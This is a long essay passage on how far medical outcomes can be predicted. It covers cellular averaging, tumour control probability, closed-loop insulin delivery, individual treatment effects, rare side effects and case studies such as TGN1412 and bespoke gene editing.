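The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic in a different way. It holds that every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. A complete calculation would contain a branch in which a certain potassium atom in the woman's liver decays before noon and another in which it does not, with weights equal to the usual probabilities. She and her doctor will be in both branches and will see one result in each, so if they ask the machine at eleven o'clock which result they will see, there is no single answer.

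The probabilities are the same on all of these readings. Rovelli's weaker version of premise 4, from his exchange with Ellis, is consistent with the evidence from cells and from radioactive decay. But if the laws and the state fix only probabilities, the argument's conclusion changes. Even with a complete description of the woman's body and surroundings and unlimited computing power, the machine could calculate only the probability that she will stay free of cancer for twenty years.

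## Outcomes that hold although the details cannot be predicted

An outcome can be so likely that the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter in practice. Nobody can predict when a particular gene in the woman's muscles will next become active, or where a particular insulin molecule will be a second from now, but her injection lowers her blood sugar almost every time. Random events in separate cells can cancel out across the body, the body can correct their effects, and many questions have the same answer whichever of these events happen.

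### Many cells and one total

Insulin makes muscle and fat cells take up glucose, and makes the liver release less of it. Suppose each of n muscle cells takes up an average amount m in an hour, with a standard deviation of σ, and chance affects every cell independently. The expected total is nm. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the total is nσ² and its standard deviation is σ√n. The relative spread of the total is therefore

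σ√n / (nm) = (σ/m) · 1/√n

If single cells vary independently by 50 per cent, the total for a hundred cells varies by 5 per cent, and the total for a billion cells by 0.0016 per cent. A fall in blood glucose of 60 milligrams per decilitre would then vary by about a thousandth of a milligram per decilitre, which no glucose meter could detect. The unpredictable paths of single insulin molecules average out in the same way, because five units of insulin contain about 2×10^16 molecules. This arithmetic underlies Hanin's argument that quantum events in the body cancel out.

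The calculation depends on the cells being independent. Cells in one body share its blood flow, hormones and temperature, so their uptake tends to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two cells is ρ, the relative spread becomes

(σ/m) · √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

As n grows, the first term under the root shrinks toward zero and the second stays the same. With a correlation of only 0.01, the total for a billion cells varies by 5 per cent, and adding more cells would not reduce this variation.

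This narrows down why the same dose lowered the woman's blood sugar by 60 on Monday and by only 35 on Tuesday. Random variation that is independent from cell to cell cannot produce a difference of 25. Either the meter was wrong or something affected many cells at once, such as a walk, a meal or the depth of the needle. That shared cause may have arisen at random, but once it existed, someone could in principle have measured it.

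### Different starts and the same end

The body regulates its temperature as well as its blood sugar. According to Arthur Guyton's standard physiology textbook, a person's core temperature changes by only about one degree when the air temperature changes by 25 to 30 degrees. A nurse can therefore predict what a healthy patient's temperature will be tomorrow without knowing whether the patient will sleep with the window open.

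Embryos can also reach the same end from very different starts. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos apart. He expected each cell to form half a larva, but they formed complete, smaller larvae. The mouse embryos that Gärtner split at the eight-cell stage likewise grew into whole mice. Someone who knew nothing about the molecules in those embryos could have predicted that each mouse would have one heart and four legs. Their weights would have been much harder to predict, because development controls weight much less tightly than the number of legs. So a forecaster needs to know which quantities the body regulates.

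Regulation also has limits. An embryo that can recover from losing half its cells at one stage may not recover from a small chemical disturbance at another. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, many pregnant women took thalidomide, a sedative that also relieved morning sickness. If a woman took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, her child could be born with shortened or missing limbs, and a single tablet was reportedly enough.

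The body can also counteract a treatment. If a healthy man injects a little insulin, his pancreas makes less of its own and his liver releases more sugar, so his blood sugar falls less than it would from the insulin's effect on his muscles alone. A forecaster with a perfect model of muscle cells but no model of the liver would predict too large a fall.

### Questions that do not depend on the details

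Suppose the doctor expects an injection to lower the woman's blood sugar by 50 milligrams per decilitre within the hour, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors follow a bell curve. The probability of some fall is 99.96 per cent, but the probability of a fall between 45 and 55 is only 26 per cent. The doctor has the same information in both cases, but the first prediction is more certain because an error would have to exceed 50, or 3.3 standard deviations, to make it wrong.

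If half the dose gives an expected fall of 25 with the same standard deviation, the probability of a fall drops to 95 per cent. A larger dose would make a fall more certain but would also make dangerously low blood sugar more likely. People can often make one outcome more certain in this way by accepting less certainty about another.

The bell curve describes ordinary variation and is a poor guide to rare failures, which usually have other causes. Apart from spoiled insulin or a large lunch, the woman may have injected into a fatty lump, which slows absorption and can form where someone injects too often. She may have picked up her slow-acting insulin by mistake. An infection or a course of steroids can make her whole body less sensitive to insulin. Fast-acting insulin also takes 10 to 20 minutes to start working and one to three hours to reach its full effect, so a meal just before the injection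 can raise her blood sugar for most of the hour. Even if her blood sugar falls, the meter may not show it, because the international standard for home meters allows an error of 15 per cent at higher glucose levels, which is 30 milligrams per decilitre at a reading of 200.

Each of these failures affects the whole body or the measurement, and none comes from the random behaviour of single molecules, so averaging over cells doesn't protect against them. But the woman can check for many of them before she injects, and records of past injections can show roughly how often the others happen. That may be enough for practical certainty about today's fall, with an error rate that depends mostly on how careful she is.

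### When one surviving cell decides the outcome

Averaging fails when the outcome depends on a few cells and not on the total. The tumour of a billion cells, each with a one in a billion chance of surviving treatment, was an example. Radiotherapists have a standard model for such cases, which they call tumour control probability, or TCP. Suppose a tumour contains N cells that could regrow it, and each survives with probability s. Each cell then dies with probability 1 − s, and if their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die is

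(1 − s)^N ≈ e^(−Ns)

The approximation holds when s is small, as Hinoto, Sakae and colleagues (2026), in *Translational tumor control probability modeling for NSCLC*, explain. Ns is the expected number of survivors. For a billion cells the formula gives:

| Chance that a cell survives | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-8 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10^-9 | 1 | 37% |
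| 10^-10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10^-11 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10^-15 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |

In the second row, a doctor could predict the number of dead cells to within a few in a billion. But the patient's future depends on the number of survivors, which has an average of one and a standard deviation of one.

A stronger treatment can make the outcome more certain even if predictions do not improve. Doctors usually divide radiation treatment for a tumour into many sessions. If the tumour starts with a billion cells and half survive each session, 30 sessions leave about one cell in a billion alive on average and give a 39 per cent chance of killing them all. Seven more sessions would raise that chance to 99 per cent, but the extra radiation would also damage the healthy tissue around the tumour, which limits how much doctors can give.

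*A TCP‐NTCP estimation module using DVHs and known radiobiological models* states the formula's main assumption, that controlling a tumour requires killing every cell that could regrow it. If the immune system can destroy the last few survivors, the real chance of control is higher than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that each cell survives or dies independently of the others and that all cells are equally sensitive to radiation. But cells far from a blood vessel get less oxygen, which makes radiation less effective, so *Spatial Metrics of Tumour Vascular Organisation Predict Radiation Efficacy* accounts for each cell's oxygen supply when calculating how many survive.

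Even a tiny resistant group can change the result. Suppose 1,000 of the billion cells each have a one in a thousand chance of surviving, and for the rest that chance, s, is 10^-11. The resistant cells add one expected survivor and lower the chance of killing the whole tumour from 99 to 36 per cent. A biopsy of a million cells would contain about one resistant cell on average.

Growth between sessions causes a different error if doctors allow for it by multiplying the expected number of survivors by a growth factor R. *Impact of Dose and Sensitivity Heterogeneity on TCP* points out that the number of cells then no longer follows a Poisson distribution, because its mean is multiplied by R and its variance by R². Suppose the expected number of survivors is one and every survivor divides once. The expected number of cells is now two, so the Poisson formula would give the chance that none remain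 as e^(−2), or 14 per cent. The chance is still e^(−1), or 37 per cent, because division cannot produce cells where none survived.

Patients also differ, so the share of tumours under control in clinical data rises less steeply with dose than it would if all patients were alike. Hinoto and colleagues fitted their model to 34 clinical studies of early-stage lung cancer, using reported tumour sizes to estimate how much the number of tumour cells varies. They attributed 3 to 15 per cent of the variation between patients to differences in cell number, and the rest to differences in how sensitive the tumours are to radiation. They inferred this from group results, because nobody had measured the sensitivity of each patient's tumour.

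If this is right, much of the uncertainty about a single patient may be reducible. A hospital that controls half of all tumours could have either of two mixes of patients. Every patient might have 0.7 expected surviving tumour cells after treatment, giving each a 50 per cent chance of control that no test could refine. Or half the patients might have 0.01 expected surviving cells and the other half 10. A test that distinguished these two groups would let doctors predict control in the first and failure in the second with near certainty.

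The predicted dose for near-certain tumour control also depends heavily on the choice of model. Hinoto and colleagues tried three formulas for how cells respond to radiation. The predicted dose ranged from 50 to 57 gray for controlling half the tumours, and from 61 to 81 gray for controlling 95 per cent of them.

### Measuring, acting a little and measuring again

Suppose unpredictable influences push the woman's blood sugar up or down by about 5 milligrams per decilitre in each five-minute interval. If nothing corrects them, the deviations add up to a standard deviation of 5 × √288, or about 85 milligrams, after a day. If a controller measures her blood sugar and removes a fifth of the deviation in each interval, the standard deviation settles at

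5 / √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 8 milligrams per decilitre

and stays there for as long as the controller works. The controller needs no forecast of what she will eat next Thursday.

Automatic insulin pumps work on this principle, which is called closed-loop delivery. A program adjusts the flow every 5 to 10 minutes using readings from a sensor under the skin, as *Closed-loop therapy* describes. Real control is less precise than in the calculation because insulin under the skin acts slowly. The pump is already late when the sensor detects a meal, and it cannot remove insulin it has delivered. Most systems are therefore "hybrid", meaning the user still tells the program about meals.

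The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose spends between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 randomised trials in type 1 diabetes. Time in range averaged 70.8 per cent, about 17 hours a day, in the adult trials and 64.1 per cent in the trials with younger participants. The adults' glucose was below 70 for 2 per cent of the time, about half an hour a day.

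Comparison groups show how much of this is due to the loop. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials of one system and finds 11.75 percentage points more time in range than with standard treatment, or nearly three extra hours a day. Small children are an especially good test because their eating and activity are hard to predict. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 13-week trial of 102 children aged two to five, in which time in range rose from 56.7 to 69.3 per cent with the loop and from 54.9 to 55.9 per cent with standard care. For type 2 diabetes, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) combined ten trials with 786 people in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* and found a gain of 22 points.

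These systems still benefit from advance notice. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that they rely on announcements of meals and exercise. A meal announcement is a small forecast, because it reaches the program before the sensor can detect the meal. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports a trial in which 24 adults used a new algorithm for three weeks with every meal announced and then for three weeks with none announced. Time in range was 82.3 per cent with announcements and 73.8 per cent without. The participants already had well-controlled diabetes, so others might do worse.

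The longer CLOSE-IT trial found a smaller difference, according to preliminary results in *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026). After 12 weeks, adults who stopped announcing meals had glucose in range 66 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7 for those who stopped. So feedback can replace much of the forecast, though perhaps not all of it.

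### Treatments with an off switch

Doctors can use feedback to adjust a treatment only if they can reduce or stop it. Esmolol, a drug that slows the heart, has a half-life of about nine minutes, so about 3 per cent is left 45 minutes after the drip stops. A doctor who is unsure how a patient will respond can therefore give a small dose and watch the effect. A gene edit, however, does not wear off, and therapeutic cells may multiply for years.

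Some researchers have therefore given the cells used in a treatment a built-in way to stop it. In 2011 Antonio Di Stasi and colleagues reported on patients who had received immune cells from a donor after a stem-cell transplant. Such cells can fight infections and cancer but may also attack the patient's tissues. The researchers had given the cells a gene for a protein that makes a cell destroy itself when a certain drug is present. The cells attacked the tissues of four patients. One dose of the drug killed more than 90 per cent of the modified cells within 30 minutes, and the reaction ended and did not return.

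Killing 90 per cent was enough because the severity of that reaction depends on how many cells are attacking. The same off switch would not be enough against a cancer that had started from one of the modified cells. If a million cancerous cells each had a one in ten chance of surviving the drug, about 100,000 would survive, and the chance that none did would be practically zero.

### What feedback cannot repair

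A controller responds to the measured value, so it cannot correct an error that it does not detect. If a glucose sensor reads 60 milligrams per decilitre too low, even a perfect controller will hold the true value 60 above the target. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* describes a fault of this kind in some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors. Their readings were too low, which could lead people to skip insulin or eat too much carbohydrate. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

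A correct glucose reading does not help if the pump stops delivering insulin. Tandem Diabetes is recalling certain Mobi insulin pumps that may detect a nonexistent blockage and then suspend insulin until the user responds to the alarm, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026). The company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automatic system in 26 people on dialysis. One had an episode of severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

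Doctors may also be measuring the wrong thing. In the 1980s they gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this treatment in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. A doctor who adjusted the dose according to the heartbeat would have thought the treatment was working, but over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

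Feedback works only if someone can notice a harm and stop it before it becomes permanent. With insulin there are usually minutes or hours in which to do so, but some harms appear too late. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with a rare vaginal cancer and found that the mothers of seven had taken the drug. Frequent check-ups during pregnancy would not have prevented this harm, because the damage occurred before birth but came to light up to two decades later.

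### Plans that avoid unpredictable things

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed Heninger and Johnson's essay on the limits of superintelligence. One argued that a well-designed superintelligence, asked to solve a problem, would come up with "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Another added that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others objected that steering requires continual intervention, and that no agent can control more than it can predict.

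A closed-loop insulin pump can keep a person's blood sugar mostly in range for months without forecasting months ahead. But it has to predict roughly what each small dose will do over the next few hours, and it has to stay connected.

Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, similarly argues for adapting to events instead of forecasting them. He estimates that nobody can predict a car's position in city traffic for much more than two minutes. Yet traffic lights that respond to the number of waiting cars can cut waiting times by more than half without forecasting traffic. He accepts that forecasts remain desirable, because some disturbances can destroy a system before it adapts. A medical mistake often cannot be corrected, whereas a badly timed traffic light delays drivers by a few minutes and can be corrected in the next cycle.

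Ageing is a good test of the commenter's reply. Suppose a planner wants to give a 50-year-old man ten more healthy years. One plan is to repair damage as it appears, by replacing a worn hip, clouded lenses or a failing heart valve. Doctors can see within months whether each repair worked, and they do not need to predict which part will fail first. The plan works as long as they can find the damage in time and reverse it, which they currently cannot do for most damage to the brain.

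A drug to slow ageing itself would be harder to plan this way, because its main result would take decades to appear. Researchers have developed "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, and a doctor could use one to adjust the dose. But nobody has shown that a drug that lowers the clock's reading also lengthens life, so the doctor could make the same mistake as those who treated extra heartbeats. Stopping the drug would also come too late if it had already caused a cancer.

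Parents can sometimes avoid passing on a genetic disease without anyone having to predict the effect of editing an embryo. Suppose both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, a disease that damages the lungs. Each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies and so the disease. The parents could have an embryo edited, but editing can change some cells and miss others, so testing a few cells doesn't establish what happened in the rest. A clinic could instead create several embryos, test them and transfer one that is free of the disease. With five embryos, the chance that at least one is free of it is 1 − (1/4)^5, or 99.9 per cent.

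The commenter is right about cases like this one, and a more capable planner would probably find more of them, but the outcome of editing the embryo is as uncertain as before. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, they usually have no healthy copy of the gene to pass on, so every embryo will have the disease and selection cannot help.

Parents could still wait and have the child treated after birth, when doctors can often try a treatment, watch the result and stop if necessary. For sickle-cell disease, doctors already remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and test them before returning them. Even this treatment includes an irreversible step, because the patient first needs chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells, and that can cause infertility. If a disease does its damage before birth, waiting doesn't help, and parents who want to prevent it by editing have to rely on a forecast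 that nobody can correct once the child is born.

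## The single patient and the rare harm

Most medical forecasts come from clinical trials. Researchers give a treatment to one group of patients, withhold it from another, and compare the average outcomes. With enough patients, they can measure the average effect as precisely as they like. But they still may not know what the treatment does to any one person.

### One patient, two outcomes

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland defined two possible outcomes for each patient, Y₁ if she gets the treatment and Y₀ if she doesn't. The individual treatment effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because she either gets the treatment or goes without. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The woman with diabetes had her injection on Monday, so nobody can observe how much her blood sugar would have changed that day without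 it.

Researchers therefore estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on each patient. The average of Y₁ − Y₀ equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀. If researchers assign patients at random, they can estimate the average of Y₁ from the treated group and the average of Y₀ from the untreated group. But these two averages don't determine the share of patients who benefit. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 40 per cent recover without it. The table shows three mixes of a hundred patients that would produce those results.

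| Type of patient | Fewest benefit | Outcomes unrelated | Most benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovers only with the drug | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Recovers either way | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Recovers neither way | 40 | 24 | 0 |

If p₁ is the share who recover with the drug and p₀ the share who recover without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

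which gives 20 to 60 per cent in this case. A trial with ten million patients would pin down p₁ and p₀ almost perfectly and leave that range as wide as before. More computation wouldn't narrow it either, because nothing in the trial's data distinguishes one mix from another.

The treatment with the best average effect can be the wrong choice for every patient. In an example from Hanin, drug A has an effect of 2 units on half of the patients and none on the rest, drug B does the reverse, and drug C has an effect of 1.1 units on everyone. Drug C has the highest average effect, but every patient would do nearly twice as well on whichever of A or B works for them.

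A doctor who knows nothing else about her patient doesn't need to know the mix. The patient is more likely to recover with the drug in all three columns, so she should prescribe it. Philip Dawid, another statistician, went further in 2000 and argued that researchers should do without claims about pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. But the mix determines how much patients could gain from better prediction. In the right-hand column, the drug stops 40 patients in a hundred from recovering, and a test that identified them would raise the recovery rate from 60 to 100 per cent. In the left-hand column, no test could raise it above 60 per cent.

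### What would narrow the range

The easiest way to narrow the range is to add an assumption. If the drug never prevents a recovery, exactly 20 per cent of patients benefit, but that assumption needs to be justified for the drug in question. For some diseases, the range is already narrow because nearly all untreated patients have the same outcome. Before insulin became available in 1922, nearly every child with type 1 diabetes died within a few years. Since the untreated survival rate, p₀, was close to zero, both limits of the range are close to p₁, so almost every child who survived on insulin survived because of it.

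Measuring something about the mechanism can also help. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the first, everyone recovers with the drug and 20 per cent recover without it. In the second, 20 per cent recover with it and 60 per cent without. Overall, 60 per cent still recover with the drug and 40 per cent without it, but the share who benefit is now exactly 80 per cent in the first group and at most 20 per cent in the second. Between 40 and 50 per cent of all patients therefore benefit.

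Records of what patients choose for themselves can also help estimate how many benefit from a drug, and Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 how to combine them with a trial. Suppose the trial shows that 40 per cent of patients would recover without the drug. Outside the trial, half of patients take the drug and all of them recover, while 80 per cent of those who decline it also recover. The decliners who recover make up 40 per cent of all patients, so they account for everyone who would recover without the drug. The half who took the drug therefore all benefited from it. The 10 per cent who declined it and did not recover might have benefited too, so the share who would benefit is between 50 and 60 per cent. This reasoning works only if the trial and the records cover the same kind of patient.

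The most direct way to test a drug's effect in a single patient is a repeated crossover, in which the patient goes through several periods on and off the drug in random order. According to Holland, such comparisons require that the patient's condition stay the same from one period to the next and that earlier doses leave no lasting effect. Someone with high blood pressure may come close to meeting both requirements. The method can't be used for an operation that can't be repeated, such as an appendectomy, or when the patient dies on the first treatment.

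### Chance that looks like a lasting difference

Stephen Senn, a statistician who has worked on drug trials for decades, warns that researchers often give a drug once, call the patients who improve "responders", and look for what makes them different from the rest. If 60 patients in a hundred improve, those 60 might always improve on the drug and the other 40 never, or every patient might have a 60 per cent chance of improving each time. After a single course, the results look the same either way. A second course would distinguish the two, because in the first case the same 60 patients would improve again, while in the second about 36 would improve both times, 48 once and 16 not at all. Without a second course, researchers could spend years searching for a responder gene that does not exist.

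One of Senn's examples is a review of paracetamol for tension headaches. Two hours after taking it, 59 per cent of people had little or no pain, compared with 49 per cent of those on placebo. If headache lengths follow a simple exponential curve, paracetamol could produce this difference by shortening every headache by a quarter. The extra ten per cent would then be headaches that would otherwise have lasted between 2 hours and about 2 hours 40 minutes. The same person may have one of those this week and a longer one next week, so we can't conclude from these figures that paracetamol works for only one person in ten.

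Hanin makes a related mistake when he repeats the claim that the ten top-selling drugs in the United States don't help 75 to 96 per cent of the patients who take them. The figures come from a 2015 article in *Nature* by Nicholas Schork, which relied on differences between treated and untreated groups. A difference of four percentage points means that at least 4 per cent of patients benefit. More may benefit, so the difference doesn't show that the drug fails to help the other 96 per cent.

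A good enough simulation of a patient would avoid Holland's problem, because a program can simulate the same body twice, once with the drug and once without. Where chance inside the body matters, the simulation would give two probabilities instead of two outcomes. But doctors could check only one run against the real patient. They would have to decide whether to trust the other based on how well the model had predicted outcomes for other people, which is also a difficulty for simulated clinical trials.

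### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The worst side effects are often so rare that a trial doesn't contain a single case. If a harm strikes each patient independently with probability p, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives them a 5 per cent chance of escaping is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is poor for a handful of patients, so the first rows of the table use the exact formula.

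| Patients treated, none harmed | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If a company has given a drug to 3,000 people without a case of liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then took the drug, 10,000 of them could develop liver failure. Practical certainty at one in a million would require three million people to take the drug without a case.

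Even this assumes that the harm has had time to appear, which the cancers from diethylstilbestrol had not. It also assumes that the harm is unusual enough for doctors to blame the drug. If 3 in 3,000 patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway and the drug doubles the risk, researchers would expect 6 heart attacks among 3,000 treated patients and 3 among 3,000 untreated patients. The standard deviation of the difference is √(6 + 3) = 3, as large as the expected difference, so chance could easily hide the difference or produce one like it.

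No amount of computing will find liver failure in data that contain no cases of it, but a new measurement sometimes lets doctors prevent a harm altogether. The HIV drug abacavir causes a dangerous allergic reaction in roughly one patient in twenty, and doctors could not tell who would react until researchers linked the reaction to a gene variant called HLA-B*57:01. In 2008 Simon Mallal and colleagues reported a trial in which doctors screened half the patients for the variant and kept abacavir from carriers. Laboratory-confirmed reactions occurred in 2.7 per cent of the unscreened patients and in none of the roughly 800 screened ones. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. Only about half of the carriers who take the drug react, so the test is much better at showing who is safe than who will be harmed.

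### Six volunteers in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attaches to CD28, a receptor on T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one from CD28 and one from recognising a target such as a fragment of a virus. *TGN1412* reports that the antibody made human T cells multiply in the laboratory without the signal from a target.

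Researchers intended TGN1412 to treat an overactive immune system by stimulating T cells. Based on mouse studies, they expected the antibody to multiply mainly regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. Monkeys seemed a better guide than mice because TGN1412 binds strongly to monkey CD28 and only weakly to the rodent version. The monkeys showed no obvious severe effects. The first human dose was 500 times smaller than the dose that had been safe in animals.

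On 13 March 2006, doctors in London injected six healthy men at about the same time. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that the men's immune systems released a flood of inflammatory proteins, known as a cytokine storm, and that all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. At least four had multiple organ failure. All six survived, but *Living in LALA land* reports that some had permanent injuries.

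Finding the explanation took years. The British regulator found that the drug was uncontaminated and correctly made. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) sequenced the receptor's gene in 25 monkeys to test another suspicion, that monkey CD28 has a slightly different shape. The part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one, and the antibody attached to it equally well. Yet monkey T cells did not produce the calcium signal that the antibody triggers in human cells.

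*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* describes a probable cause of the six men's illness, which researchers proposed in 2010. After an infection, some T cells stay in the tissues as effector memory cells, ready to release inflammatory proteins if the infection returns. These cells carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys used for safety tests, so the antibody could activate them in the six men but not in the monkeys. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's stem, the Fc region, which other immune cells can bind.

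Chance had little to do with the six men's reactions. If the probability of such a reaction had been less than 61 per cent, all six would have reacted less than one time in twenty. The harm was common, but nobody had foreseen it, and its cause was present in human tissue before the trial began. An experiment using the methods of the time could have found that cause and reduced the uncertainty. In 2007 Richard Stebbings and colleagues got human blood cells to release large amounts of the inflammatory proteins by fixing TGN1412 to a plastic surface instead of letting it float freely.

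One calculation would have helped too. In a 70-kilogram man, the dose was 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, or roughly 19 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half of the CD28 receptors at about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the share it occupied was about

19 / (19 + 1.9) ≈ 91 per cent

A dose a hundred times smaller would have occupied about 9 per cent of the receptors. Anyone could have worked this out on paper and seen that the "small" first dose was close to the maximum effect. The calculation would not have shown that the effect was dangerous, because monkeys had tolerated far higher doses. A superhuman computer with all the data of early 2006 would have had the same reassuring animal results. At best it could have flagged that nobody had checked whether monkey memory cells carry CD28, and proposed the experiment. When researchers later gave the same antibody to new volunteers,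 they began at a thousandth of the London dose and saw no cytokine storm.

The hepatitis drug fialuridine is a similar case. Five volunteers in a 1993 trial by the US National Institutes of Health died after the drug damaged their livers. Researchers later found that a protein carries the drug into human mitochondria but not into mouse mitochondria.

### An infant in Philadelphia

KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. His liver could not make enough of an enzyme that clears ammonia, a poisonous product of protein digestion. About half of infants with this condition die early. One cause of KJ's disease was a single wrong DNA letter that made his cells stop building the enzyme before it was complete. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed a base editor for him, a molecular tool that changes one letter without cutting through both strands of DNA.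 Tiny particles of fat entered his liver cells carrying instructions for making the editor.

Computation is useful for this kind of design because the genome's sequence is known. A guide molecule takes the editor to a stretch of about 20 letters, and the two strands of human DNA offer about 6×10^9 starting points for such a stretch. If the letters were random, the chance of finding an exact copy of the target elsewhere would be about 1 in 200, but about 180 stretches would differ from it by at most three letters. About 11 of those would also have the two adjacent letters that the editor needs. The real genome isn't random, so software searches the actual sequence for places where the editor might make an unintended change. KJ's team used such searches and laboratory tests, then looked for unintended changes in human liver cells.

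The team also tested the treatment in mice and monkeys. The editor corrected 42 per cent of liver cells in the mice, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*, and the researchers checked the monkeys for toxic effects. These tests did not establish the right dose for KJ. In February 2025 the team gave him a low dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, and watched him for about three weeks. By April they had given him two more infusions, each of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. This was a limited form of feedback control, because the doctors could have stopped after any infusion but could not have reversed an edit.

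A year after the first infusion, the hospital reported in *Children's Hospital of Philadelphia Marks One-Year Anniversary* (2026) that KJ was walking and talking and had had no serious side effects. He could eat more protein, needed less medicine and had better control of his ammonia during colds. His doctors do not call this a cure. They don't know what share of his liver cells carries the correction, because they judged taking a sample too risky. No one knows how long the benefit will last, or whether an undetected edit will cause cancer in thirty years. As the first row of the table shows, one patient without serious harm rules out very little. The case for safety rests mostly on the laboratory and animal tests, and on what doctors had learned from other treatments that use similar particles.

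A month after KJ's first infusion, a personalised base editor killed a six-year-old girl in Shanghai, as *Science* and Retraction Watch (2026) later revealed. She had a developmental disorder that usually does not shorten life. Palmgren (2026) explains in *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* that her editor was too large for one virus, so its designers split it between two. Doctors infused trillions of these viruses into her spinal fluid, and she died of a severe immune reaction seven days later. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that the hospital's ethics board concluded her death was "definitely related" to the treatment.

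Unlike in London, the animal tests had shown signs of harm. All four monkeys in the safety study had moderate or severe liver damage and one also had kidney damage, according to Telecinco's *Una niña de seis años muere tras una terapia experimental* (2026), and the board had approved the trial without reviewing the study's final report. Finding the right letter to change was the more computable part of the problem, but the doctors could not use it to predict how the girl's immune system would react to the viruses.

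### The plausible mechanism route

The US Food and Drug Administration wants to make treatments like KJ's easier to approve. In November 2025 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, described a "plausible mechanism" route and used KJ as an example. On 23 February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance for diseases so rare that randomised trials are not feasible. Developers have to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, aim the treatment at it or at its immediate effects, and confirm that the treatment hit its target. They also need good records of how untreated patients fare and evidence that treated patients do better.

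The records substitute for Holland's missing Y₀, the outcome a treated patient would have had without treatment. They work well when untreated patients almost never improve, and less well as improvement becomes more common. If one child in ten would improve without treatment, all three children in a three-child trial would improve by luck once in a thousand trials. If half would improve without treatment, this would happen once in eight trials. The FDA accordingly asks for results strong enough to exclude chance findings.

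A second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), appeared in October and deals with the next patient, who has the same disease but a different mutation. It would let one licence cover a family of editors within agreed limits. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that in most cases a developer could add a new version using laboratory data alone, if the link between those data and results in patients is well understood and predictable. Otherwise the FDA expects clinical data. That condition can be hard to judge, as it was for TGN1412, whose laboratory and animal results seemed to predict safety.

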